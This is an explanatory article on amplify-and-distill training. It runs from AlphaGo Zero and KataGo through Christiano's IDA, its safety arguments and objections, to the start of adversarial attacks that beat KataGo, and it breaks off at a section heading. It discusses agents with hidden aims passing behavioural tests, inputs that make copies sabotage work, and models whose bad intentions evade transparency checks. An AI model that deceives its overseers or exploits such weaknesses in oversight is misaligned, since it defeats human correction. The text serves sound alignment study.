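# What exploitable superhuman Go engines reveal about the safety of amplify-and-distill training

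## What is amplify-and-distill training, and why is a Go engine its standard example?

Amplify-and-distill training improves a machine-learning model by teaching it to imitate a slower, better decision procedure that uses the model. Developers alternate between two steps. In amplification, a search algorithm or a human coordinator calls the model many times and reaches better decisions than one call would give. In distillation, the developers train a fast model to reproduce those decisions in a single call. The new model then replaces the old one in the slow procedure, which makes the procedure stronger, and the developers repeat both steps.

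The best-known systems of this kind play the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. KataGo (2019), an open-source engine, runs the same loop with a fraction of the computation. Go became the standard example outside games when Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presented that program as a proof of concept for a way of aligning AI, that is, of building systems that try to do what their overseers want. His proposal, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), keeps the two steps but replaces the Go engine's search with a human.

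### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means that the opponent can capture it on the next move. Players may not recreate an earlier position of the whole board, since otherwise they could capture and recapture the same stone forever.

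Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups can permanently avoid capture. A group usually does this by enclosing two separate empty points, which players call eyes. Suppose a black group has two eyes and White has filled every liberty around the outside. A white stone placed in one eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black still has the other eye. White would need to fill both eyes in one turn to capture the group, so it is alive. A group that cannot make two eyes, join a living group or capture the stones around it is usually dead, even while it is still on the board, because the opponent can capture it at any time. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the result often depends on which has more liberties, so strong players count them carefully.

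A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers need a rule that works without agreement, and most engines use some form of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp's page *The game of Go* sets out. Under these rules, a player scores one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty point that reaches only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points connects it to a stone of that colour. White normally gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second.

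These rules, read literally, treat dead stones as alive. If a single doomed white stone sits in a large black area, the empty points around it connect to both colours, so Black scores nothing for them until she captures the stone. KataGo uses a slightly more lenient version, which removes enemy stones inside territory surrounded by pass-alive groups. KataGo's rules page defines a pass-alive group as one that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited consecutive moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, held their matches against KataGo under this version, which was at least as common in its training as any other rule set.

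### One turn of the loop in AlphaGo Zero

An AlphaGo Zero player consists of a neural network and a search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write the network as a function

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position (the last eight boards, plus whose turn it is) and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The policy head outputs $p$, a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. The value head outputs $v$, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the current player's chance of winning. Both heads sit on top of the same stack of layers.

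Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs to look ahead. It grows a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Each simulation walks down from the root, and at every position it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This is the PUCT rule, and its symbols mean the following:

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the value estimates from all simulations that have gone through move $a$, seen from the side of the player who is choosing.
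- $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy head gave to the move.
- $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have already tried the move, and the sum under the root adds up these counts for all moves $b$ from the same position.
- $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. KataGo's is 1.1.

The first term is higher for moves that have done well so far. The second, the exploration bonus, is higher for moves with a high prior and shrinks as they are visited. In an invented position after 100 simulations, with $c_{\text{puct}}$ at 1.1, move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is about 0.18. Move B has the same average value, a prior of 0.02 and a single visit, so its total is 0.21 and the next simulation tries it. If B's average value stays at 0.10, its total falls to about 0.17 and the search goes back to A. An untried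 move with a prior of one in a thousand would have an exploration bonus of only 0.011, so the search would take much longer to try it.

When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it once. The output $p$ supplies the priors for the moves from there, and $v$ travels back up the path into the averages $Q$. AlphaGo Zero does this 1,600 times per move, in about 0.4 seconds. The number of such steps, or visits, is the usual measure of how much an engine searches. At the end the visit counts give a new probability for each move:

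$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the program varies its moves. For the first 30 moves of a training game, $\tau$ is 1, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visit counts. After that, it plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that every legal move has some chance of being tried.

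To produce training data, the program plays both sides of a game in this way. The game stops when both sides pass, when one resigns or when it reaches a maximum length. Finished boards go through Tromp-Taylor scoring, because human rules give no well-defined score where the borders are still open. (Resignation saves computing time, and the developers set its threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations threw away a winnable game.) Every position then gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

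$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, so it trains the policy head to match the move probabilities produced by the search. This is the distillation step. The last term keeps the weights small. A new network takes over generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. It then guides a stronger search, which produces better training targets for the next network.

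Search makes the program much stronger. After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network without search, playing its most probable move each turn, was rated 3,055. That is still close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

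### KataGo's version

KataGo keeps this structure but uses computation more efficiently. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on about 27 Nvidia V100 chips, or 513 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on one such chip. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Training continued for years, and by the time Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, its newest networks had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that the policy head alone, with no search, played at about the level of a top-100 European player.

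Wu reduced the compute needed for training partly by balancing two conflicting needs. The policy head needs deep searches to learn from, because a shallow search rarely departs far from the prior. The value head needs many games, because each game yields one win or loss however many moves it contains. So KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of the moves (600 visits at first, later 1,000) and quickly on the rest, and only the deep searches become training examples. Wu also gave the network extra outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end. These aren't used to choose moves, but they help training by showing which region of the board the network misjudged, information that a win or loss alone doesn't provide.

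KataGo adds hand-made input features that AlphaGo Zero did not use, but it still starts from random play and learns only from its own games. The design remains in use. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for training a chess engine on a small budget.

### Expert iteration

The general name for this kind of training, expert iteration, comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which appeared a few months before AlphaGo Zero and developed the algorithm independently. It compares the algorithm to human thought, in which quick intuition guides slow analysis and repeated analysis sharpens intuition. A neural network, called the apprentice, supplies the intuition, and a tree search, called the expert, supplies the analysis. In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate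 positions, the expert works out what to do in each position, and a new apprentice trains on the expert's answers. The new apprentice then guides the search to make a better expert.

The speed of improvement depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it is built on, which caps the gain from each round, and on how closely the next apprentice matches that expert. Improvement stalls if the search adds little or the network copies the expert badly.

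The test game was Hex on a 9×9 board, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Anthony and colleagues compared two targets for the apprentice to copy. One network learned only the move that the search chose, and another learned the whole distribution of the search's visits across moves. Their error rates in predicting the chosen move were similar (47.0% and 47.7%), but the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equally good, their visit counts are also close, so the network is penalized little for confusing them, and training puts more weight on the positions where the choice matters. AlphaGo Zero uses the same kind of target. Search guided by the network won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. The final program, with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a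 champion program with a hand-built theorem prover.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Go and Hex have a winner. Most of what people want from an AI system has no such test, and Christiano designed IDA for that case. The whole procedure fits in three lines, with A for the model and H for a human overseer, the person whose judgements supply the training signal:

```
A ← random initialisation
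repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

Amplify(H, A) is the human H working with many copies of the model A. Distill trains a new model to do quickly what that team does slowly. It is restricted to narrow methods such as imitation, which leave the model little room to develop its own behaviour.

The usual illustration is a personal assistant. H first trains a model, A[0], to answer email and arrange meetings roughly as H would. The example assumes that imitation can get this far. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it is faster and can run in many copies. H can now ask one copy to find a time for a client's weekly team meeting, another to decide what to order for the client's lunch, and a third to balance the client's budget, then combine their answers. This team is slow and expensive to run, but it makes better decisions than H alone. Training then produces A[1], which imitates the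 whole team in one quick call. H then works with copies of A[1], A[2] learns to imitate the new team, and so on. The hope is that, if neither forming the team nor training a model to imitate it damages alignment, later assistants will be far more capable than H and still aligned with H.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a working training procedure for answering questions. The human H breaks a question into subquestions, the model answers each of them, and H combines the results. For example, to find where an item ends up after 64 applications of a permutation, H can ask where it is after 32, then ask where another 32 would take it from there. At first the model's answers are noise, so it can learn only what H can work out unaided. Once the model can answer simple questions, H can use those answers to solve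 slightly harder ones. A second network learns to imitate H's part, so H doesn't have to help answer every training question. The finished model answers in one step and need not follow H's decomposition; it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested amplify-and-distill training on five small algorithmic tasks, including a permutation problem and finding distances in a graph. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program stood in for the human who breaks each question into smaller ones, so the experiments leave open whether people can break up messy real questions in the same way.

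### Christiano's comparison

Christiano called AlphaGo Zero "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy". He worried that reinforcement learning needs a reward function to maximise, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. As he describes it, AlphaGo Zero instead repeatedly applies an operation that improves a policy, until the policy approaches a fixed point where the operation no longer changes it. If someone found an operation that made a policy more capable and left its alignment intact, the same algorithm could produce a powerful and aligned system. He did not think Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) was such an operation, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he wrote that letting a nearly aligned policy think for longer might.

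Christiano's description differs from the AlphaGo Zero paper on one point. He describes the amplifier as MCTS plus "using a rollout to see who wins". In computer Go, a rollout is a fast game that the program plays to the end from the position under study, to estimate who is ahead. Earlier versions of AlphaGo ran rollouts inside their search, but AlphaGo Zero's search stops at a new position and uses the value head's estimate instead. The result of a complete game is used in the loop as the training target for $v$. Christiano correctly says earlier in the post that $v$ learns to predict the winner when AlphaGo plays both sides, and he may have meant the self-play game by "rollout". The slip doesn't affect his argument, but it obscures the fact that the policy head learns from the search and the value head learns from the outcomes of games.

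| | AlphaGo Zero and KataGo | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One network with a policy head and a value head | A general assistant or question-answerer, A |
| Amplifier | MCTS, guided by $p$ and $v$ | A human, H, who delegates to many copies of A |
| Distillation target | The visit distribution $\pi$ for $p$; the game result $z$ for $v$ | The decisions or answers of Amplify(H, A) |
| Source of ground truth | The rules of Go, which decide who won | No external objective; H's judgement in splitting tasks and combining answers |

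Christiano and colleagues call the last row the key difference between their method and expert iteration. In a comment on the 2019 repost of his essay, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

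## What does it mean to say that each step preserves safety?

Because IDA has no final score to check against, the case for its safety rests on an argument by induction: if a property holds at the start and survives every step, it holds however many steps follow. With A[n] for the model after n rounds, the argument has three premises:

1. The first model, A[0], is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, so is the team Amplify(H, A[n]).
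3. If that team is aligned, so is the model distilled from it, A[n+1].

If all three premises are true, every later model is aligned, however many rounds the developers run. The argument is valid in form, but its premises may be false, or "aligned" may not mean the same thing in each.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of IDA lists the two preservation premises as properties that IDA would need. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, refers newcomers to this summary. Cotra adds a requirement about capability, that at least some human experts must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems if they can keep delegating to assistants. She calls these conditions necessary and probably not sufficient, and describes IDA as a template whose Amplify and Distill steps nobody has fully specified. No one has shown that any procedure meets these conditions.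 The FAQ likewise calls it an open question how to make aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and acknowledged a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces.

The induction argument also requires each round to preserve safety fully, because small losses compound. If each round kept 99% of whatever makes a model safe (an invented figure), only 37% would remain after 100 rounds. The FAQ responds that imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from further training, in which the overseer rewards good actions, questions the model about its reasoning and penalises subversive answers. The FAQ calls it a common misconception that the agenda consists only of running a model for longer, imitating the result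 and repeating, as AlphaGo Zero does with its policy. This means that Christiano considered the version of IDA that most resembles a Go engine incomplete.

According to the FAQ, the property that each step of the induction should preserve is corrigibility rather than alignment itself. Corrigibility combines the wish to help with extreme caution about whether one is really helping, so a corrigible model asks its overseer when it is unsure. Christiano has two intuitions here: that the core of corrigibility is simple enough for a model to learn, and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more corrigible. If the second is right, small errors shrink from round to round instead of accumulating. The FAQ proves neither, and reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if they were false.

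### Four properties called safety

People who call a system safe may have any of four properties in mind:

- **Good average behaviour.** The system does well on the inputs it usually meets.
- **Reliability.** Whatever the input, the system has only a small probability of failing by chance.
- **Security.** It is hard to find an input on which the system behaves badly.
- **Right aims.** The system is trying to do what its overseer wants, even if it sometimes does so badly.

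A model could answer every question well except for one particular sentence, to which it always gives a harmful reply. Its average behaviour would be almost perfect, but its security would depend entirely on how hard that sentence is to find. Another model might fail at random on one call in a hundred, on any input. An attacker would gain nothing by choosing the input carefully, but anyone who called the model often would soon see a failure.

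Ordinary testing mostly measures average behaviour. A system that fails on 3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests, and a system that fails on one input in a million will almost certainly pass them all. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Adding a safety term to the training objective doesn't remove the problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds when the inputs in deployment differ from those in training.

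Safety on average is enough for some purposes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that training with a related method, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, might suffice in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable and developers can keep training the system while it is in use. The argument explicitly allows for some misaligned outputs, so it would not cover a system whose first serious mistake was irreversible.

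An agent with the wrong aims can pass every behavioural test. Christiano imagines aliens who breed and train humans to solve alien mathematics problems. The humans solve every problem they get, so the aliens conclude that they are faithful workers. But the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and they would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape. Conversely, a well-meaning assistant can blunder in a situation it doesn't understand.

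Each step of the loop can keep one of these properties and lose another. A distilled model can match its teacher on nearly all training inputs and go wrong on a rare one, which preserves average performance but damages security. Amplification can lose the right aims even if every member of the team has them. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know the subgoal's purpose, pursues it competently by counting every view three times.

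### Failures by chance

Christiano examined random failures in 2016. He modelled an imperfect agent as a draw from a mixture: with probability 1−ε the draw is an agent that behaves well on every input, and with the small probability ε it is an adversary. If a team makes k independent calls to such agents and one bad answer spoils the result, the team fails with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

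With ε at 1%, a team that makes ten calls fails 9.6% of the time, and one that makes 100 calls fails 63% of the time. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the team, including its failures, so the failure rate compounds across rounds. With ten calls per round, it is 9.6% after one round, 63% after two and more than 99.99% after three.

Engineers have a standard remedy for unreliable computers, which is to run each calculation three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three runs fail, which has probability

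$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3$$

This lowers the failure rate of each step from 1% to about 0.03%. Voting this way on all 100 steps takes 300 calls and lowers the team's failure rate from 63% to about 3%.

The remedy can even make failures rarer with each round. Suppose that each round makes ten calls and decides each one by a majority vote of three. A starting failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and to 0.03% after two. But a starting rate of 5% rises to 7% and then to 13%. The rate falls only if it starts below about 3.5%. Christiano likewise held that reliability amplification, his name for this kind of remedy, works only if the initial system is reliable enough.

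All of this arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently. If an input makes every copy fail, the vote fails too, no matter how many copies vote.

#### Approval voting among copies

A simple majority also needs a single right answer. If someone asks three good advisers to plan a project, they may produce three different good plans, and no plan will have a majority. Christiano therefore proposed a vote on proposals:

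1. The system draws three agents and lets them discuss the problem.
2. Each agent proposes an action.
3. Each agent states which of the three proposals it approves.
4. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

The scheme fails if two of the three agents are adversaries, but the chance of this is proportional to ε², so it matters little when ε is small. The important case is a single adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would select the adversary's a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be ε, the same as with one agent. The scheme therefore improves safety only if the two good agents recognise good proposals better than chance.

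Christiano named several ways in which a step might fail to preserve safety. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. In a long task, the first action may make sense only as part of one agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the others can't carry on unless they have all agreed on a plan that any of them could follow. The scheme also relies on the agents being about equally able, because a much smarter adversary could make proposals whose flaws the others can't see.

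Voting has a cost in capability as well, because agents who spend time criticising one another have less time for the task. Christiano wrote the trade-off as a condition. Let a reliability step divide the failure rate by R and cost an amount Δ of capability. Let a capability step multiply the failure rate by R′ and add Δ′ of capability. Both can improve over the long run if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}$$

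If developers take m capability steps and n reliability steps, capability rises overall when mΔ′ is greater than nΔ, and the failure rate falls overall when n log R is greater than m log R′. Some mix of steps meets both conditions exactly when the inequality holds. For instance, if a capability step makes failures ten times as frequent and a reliability step halves them, it takes about 3.3 reliability steps to offset the added failures from one capability step. A capability step must therefore add more than about 3.3 times as much capability as a reliability step removes.

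If voting reduced ε to something like ε², the condition would be easy to meet for small enough ε. Christiano called that roughly the best case and thought a reduction by a constant factor was more likely in practice. He considered the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

### Inputs that defeat every copy

Christiano wanted a separate fix, security amplification, for inputs that mislead every copy. His example is an argument that persuades a copy of himself to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies saw the same argument, all ten would sabotage it. He calls such an input an attack, and measures security by how hard it is to find one.

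He wanted each round to multiply that difficulty. If every round doubles the work an attacker must do, 20 rounds make an attack about a million times harder, whereas adding an hour of work per round would add only 20 hours in total. The process starts with a human overseer, who is vulnerable to trickery, threats and confusing interfaces. A model that imitates the overseer well will also imitate these weaknesses, so he hoped each round would remove a share of them.

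#### Meta-execution

The method he proposed, meta-execution, prevents any single agent from looking at a whole input. The work consists of messages, which contain text and pointers to other messages. An agent at first reads only the top message. It can then follow a pointer, start another agent, ask an agent a question or send back a reply.

Christiano illustrates this with an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a group of agents can work out what the phrase means without any of them receiving it as text. One agent learns only that there is a string with a certain list of characters. It has the string split into words and assigns each word to a separate agent, which can answer questions about that word. Other agents use pointers to build up the meaning as something like "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]", where each bracket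 stands for something that another agent is handling.

An attacker could still win by creating a situation that leads the agents to write the fatal phrase themselves. The agents can make this harder by varying their wording at random. Christiano admits that the phrase may still turn up by accident in a long enough computation, and he relies on voting to handle those cases.

Persuasive falsehoods are harder to break up, since at some point an agent has to judge whether the argument is good. Christiano suggests that agents examine a summary of the reasoning ("I concluded [x] from [a] and [b]") and ask whether those steps should have convinced them. A sufficiently clever argument might survive this check, a check of the check, and so on. Such an argument would limit how secure the system could become, no matter how many rounds were run. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example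 that was also plainly wrong, which is weak evidence that none exists.

#### Are the small pieces safe?

In a later essay, Christiano tried to make the hope precise. He imagines drawing questions at random from a very broad distribution µ, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so that rare, contrived questions are complex and common ones are simple. Let k⁰ be the complexity below which questions no longer break down into simpler ones, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, the group can divide any dangerous question into pieces that are too simple to contain an attack.

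Dividing a question makes it simpler if the pieces contain little information about the original. "When did [a] happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the effects of the Spanish flu. µ is constructed so that half of its draws are pieces of other random questions, so a piece that fits many questions is common and therefore simple. If a question is divided into 16 pieces, each piece must discard about five bits of information about the original to be simpler than it. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was wrong and hoped that someone would find a better one.

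Christiano also estimated how thoroughly people could test the small pieces. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. Deliberately searching for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so a dedicated team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million (10⁸) random questions. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that this many questions contained no attack on a careful overseer. He felt quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and he didn't know where in between the attacks would begin. The estimate assumes a human overseer who knows about the dangers, so it does not apply to a neural network.

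AlphaGo Zero's search consults the same network at every step. Meta-execution would also call the same agent many times, but it relies on changing what the agent sees at each call. If people can make meta-execution work, this is a real difference between the two forms of amplification.

Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution can't work on its own. Elsewhere he discusses the serious difficulty that some skills can't be broken into smaller steps. A translator may know how to render a French sentence without being able to explain how. If no agent may look at the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may be able to do little more than suggest looking the words up in a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept such losses if enough copies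 of the impoverished agent could still reason their way to arbitrarily difficult conclusions, but nobody had shown that they could.

Security amplification followed by distillation has a further limit even if everything works. Christiano wrote that it removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. The learning process adds its own vulnerabilities, and a given network may be unable to represent a secure policy. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so a flaw in its play can't have come from a human player.

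### Objections to the amplification step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged the proposal in 2018, and Christiano answered point by point. Yudkowsky first objected to the amplification premise. He argued that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, because good people who each carry out one small step of a large computation may have no idea what it does. He imagined agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of it, and are then replaced by new agents. He asked whether they could use an advanced optimisation method to design something. If the group understood the method but no member did, no member could tell whether the group was using it for good or ill.

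Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, and said his argument didn't assume it. In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that if the agents unknowingly ran a misaligned optimiser, "we're back to square one". Whether people can break hard intellectual work into pieces and still keep it under control remained in dispute, and he proposed settling that by experiment.

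Yudkowsky also questioned the analogy with Go. He attributed AlphaGo's alignment to the exact loss function at the end of the search. He contrasted AlphaGo with a loop in which one Go-playing network improves its move somewhat by running longer, and a second network learns to produce the result directly. Without an outside score, nothing in this loop shows whether further rounds still improve the play. The loop can only converge on the opinions the original network would have reached by running longer. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected human thinking to eventually converge on good enough answers.

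### Objections to the distillation step

Yudkowsky found exact imitation promising. Training can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy human would avoid this problem, since its work would have only the properties that the human's work has. But a copy that merely passes for human gives no protection against anything a human judge can't detect. A machine able to imitate people perfectly would also probably have to be smarter than they are, so developers would need a dangerous system before they could begin.

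Christiano also considered perfect imitation implausible and said that he wasn't relying on it. He relied on informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer understands a weaker model's reasoning well enough to recognise a harmful action, and on a way to find or rule out the situations in which a model would behave badly. Christiano wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

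The same difficulty came up in the comments on the 2019 repost of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay. A commenter, Ofer, pointed out that an arbitrary supervised-learning update to $p$ and $v$ is not safe either, and thought that making the Distill step safe was the hardest challenge of the approach. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, directed him to Christiano's "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance". Ofer then doubted that a developer who used only trustworthy forms of training could keep up with one who used any method that worked. He gave a 5% chance that an aligned IDA system would take at most twice as long to build as an unaligned one. Christiano had been much more hopeful in 2017, when he said the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning agents was "perhaps as high as 50%".

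#### Christiano's reply on the worst case

Christiano's worst-case essay separates two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, the system meets something new and performs badly, and it may behave erratically or even serve an attacker. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and focused on malign ones. He still named the difficulty of worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible.

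One of the three techniques Christiano discusses is adversarial training, in which a second program, the adversary, searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model on what it finds. There may always be another failure to find. If finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds, as Christiano supposes, a year of searching would turn up 24 failures, and a thousand years only 34. The model will be used in far more situations after release than in any laboratory, so some of the remaining failures will appear then. To help the adversary, developers could let it alter the model's internal computation directly, or they could amplify the adversary itself.

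Verification aims to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs require a precise definition of bad behaviour and are very hard to obtain for large networks. Christiano hoped that amplification could help by letting verification extend trust one round at a time, starting from a trusted description of the overseer in the first round.

The third technique, transparency, means looking inside the model to see what it is thinking. In the story of the alien mathematicians, this would reveal the humans' wish to escape. Christiano warns against relying on it as a filter, because developers who discard every model whose bad intentions they can read may select one whose bad intentions they can't.

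These techniques need an overseer who is stronger than the model under test, and IDA is meant to supply one. According to the FAQ, the amplified team is much stronger than the old model, and the new model falls somewhere in between. The team can therefore audit the new model's reasoning at random and penalise subversion heavily.

One commenter pointed out that the overseer is only guaranteed to perform well on average, so it may miss an obscure flaw in the next model, which would break the induction. Christiano replied that looking for such flaws should itself be a large part of the overseer's training, perhaps half. An overseer that fails at 10% of its searches would then waste 10% of the tests, rather than approve a model that misbehaves on 10% of inputs. He hoped this would turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. He acknowledged that simply asking for an input that causes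 malign behaviour wouldn't work, and that finding a version that would work was an important research goal.

The reply holds if repeated searches miss different things. If they all miss the same kind of input, adding searches helps as little as adding voters when every copy shares a flaw. Wei Dai had raised much the same concern about red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. He argued that a red team finds the kinds of flaw its own abilities let it find, so its results are weak evidence about what an attacker with different abilities would find.

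Yudkowsky predicted that such flaws would persist as "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary by the standards of the training data but still break the intended behaviour. He thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano answered that IDA only needs to avoid catastrophe by a wide margin and can tolerate lesser errors. He also predicted that, given enough data and a large enough network, adversarial training would probably make a model robust to small adversarial changes in its inputs, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

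## How were superhuman Go engines beaten?

Researchers can use Go to test how hard it is to find an input that defeats a highly trained system. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest public engine, and it had learned entirely from games against an opponent that was trying to win, so training should already have removed any easily found weakness. They still found two attacks that beat it. The pass attack gets KataGo to end the game too early. The cyclic attack gets it to build a large ring of stones and leave the ring undefended until the adversary can capture it.

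### The rules for the attacker

The adversary plays ordinary games of Go and cannot tamper with the board, the clock or the victim's computation. Like most AI products after release, the victim is frozen, so it does not learn from its losses. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read the output but cannot see the weights, which Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of the engine has at least this much access.

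An attack must also use little computation and exploit a specific weakness. A better engine than KataGo, or an equal one allowed to search for longer, would also win most games, but those wins would be weak evidence of flaws in KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the adversary's computation as well as its wins. They also looked for a circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. An adversary that was simply better at Go would not produce such a circle.

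A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. Nobody can compute this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A trained adversary gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

### How to train an adversary

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with the same loop that produced KataGo but changed the opponent. In self-play, a program plays both sides and learns from both. In their version, called victim-play, the adversary plays against a victim whose network stays fixed, and it learns only from its own turns because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim.

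The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time, and one evaluation takes about a forty-eighth as much compute. It starts from random weights, partly because the attacker has no access to KataGo's weights and partly because a random start encourages the adversary to explore odd strategies instead of becoming another good Go player. The adversary loses nearly every game at first, but KataGo's extra training targets let it learn from lost games too.

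#### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

Ordinary MCTS uses the player's own network to model the opponent and searches for the opponent's best reply. This suits self-play, but it undervalues traps that the actual opponent would fall for. Suppose a trap wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim answers correctly, and the victim ignores it 95% of the time. Once ordinary search has found the correct answer, it treats that answer as the opponent's reply and gives the trap a near-zero chance of winning. A search that modeled the victim's actual play would put the chance at 95%.

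Wang and colleagues' adversarial MCTS does the latter. At the adversary's own turns, it picks moves with a version of the PUCT rule. At the victim's turns, the sampling variant (A-MCTS-S) draws a move $a$ from the victim's policy head:

$$a \sim \pi^{v}(\cdot \mid s)$$

where $\pi^{v}$ is the probability that the head gives to each move in position $s$. The averages and visit counts that steer the search include only the positions where the adversary is to move, plus finished games.

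Sampling perfectly models a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does. The recursive variant (A-MCTS-R) corrects this by running a complete search for the victim at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's tree. This takes much more computation, which grows in proportion to the victim's search. An adversary with 600 visits modelling a victim with 4,096 visits could need about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly to see how much a more accurate model would help.

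#### A curriculum of victims

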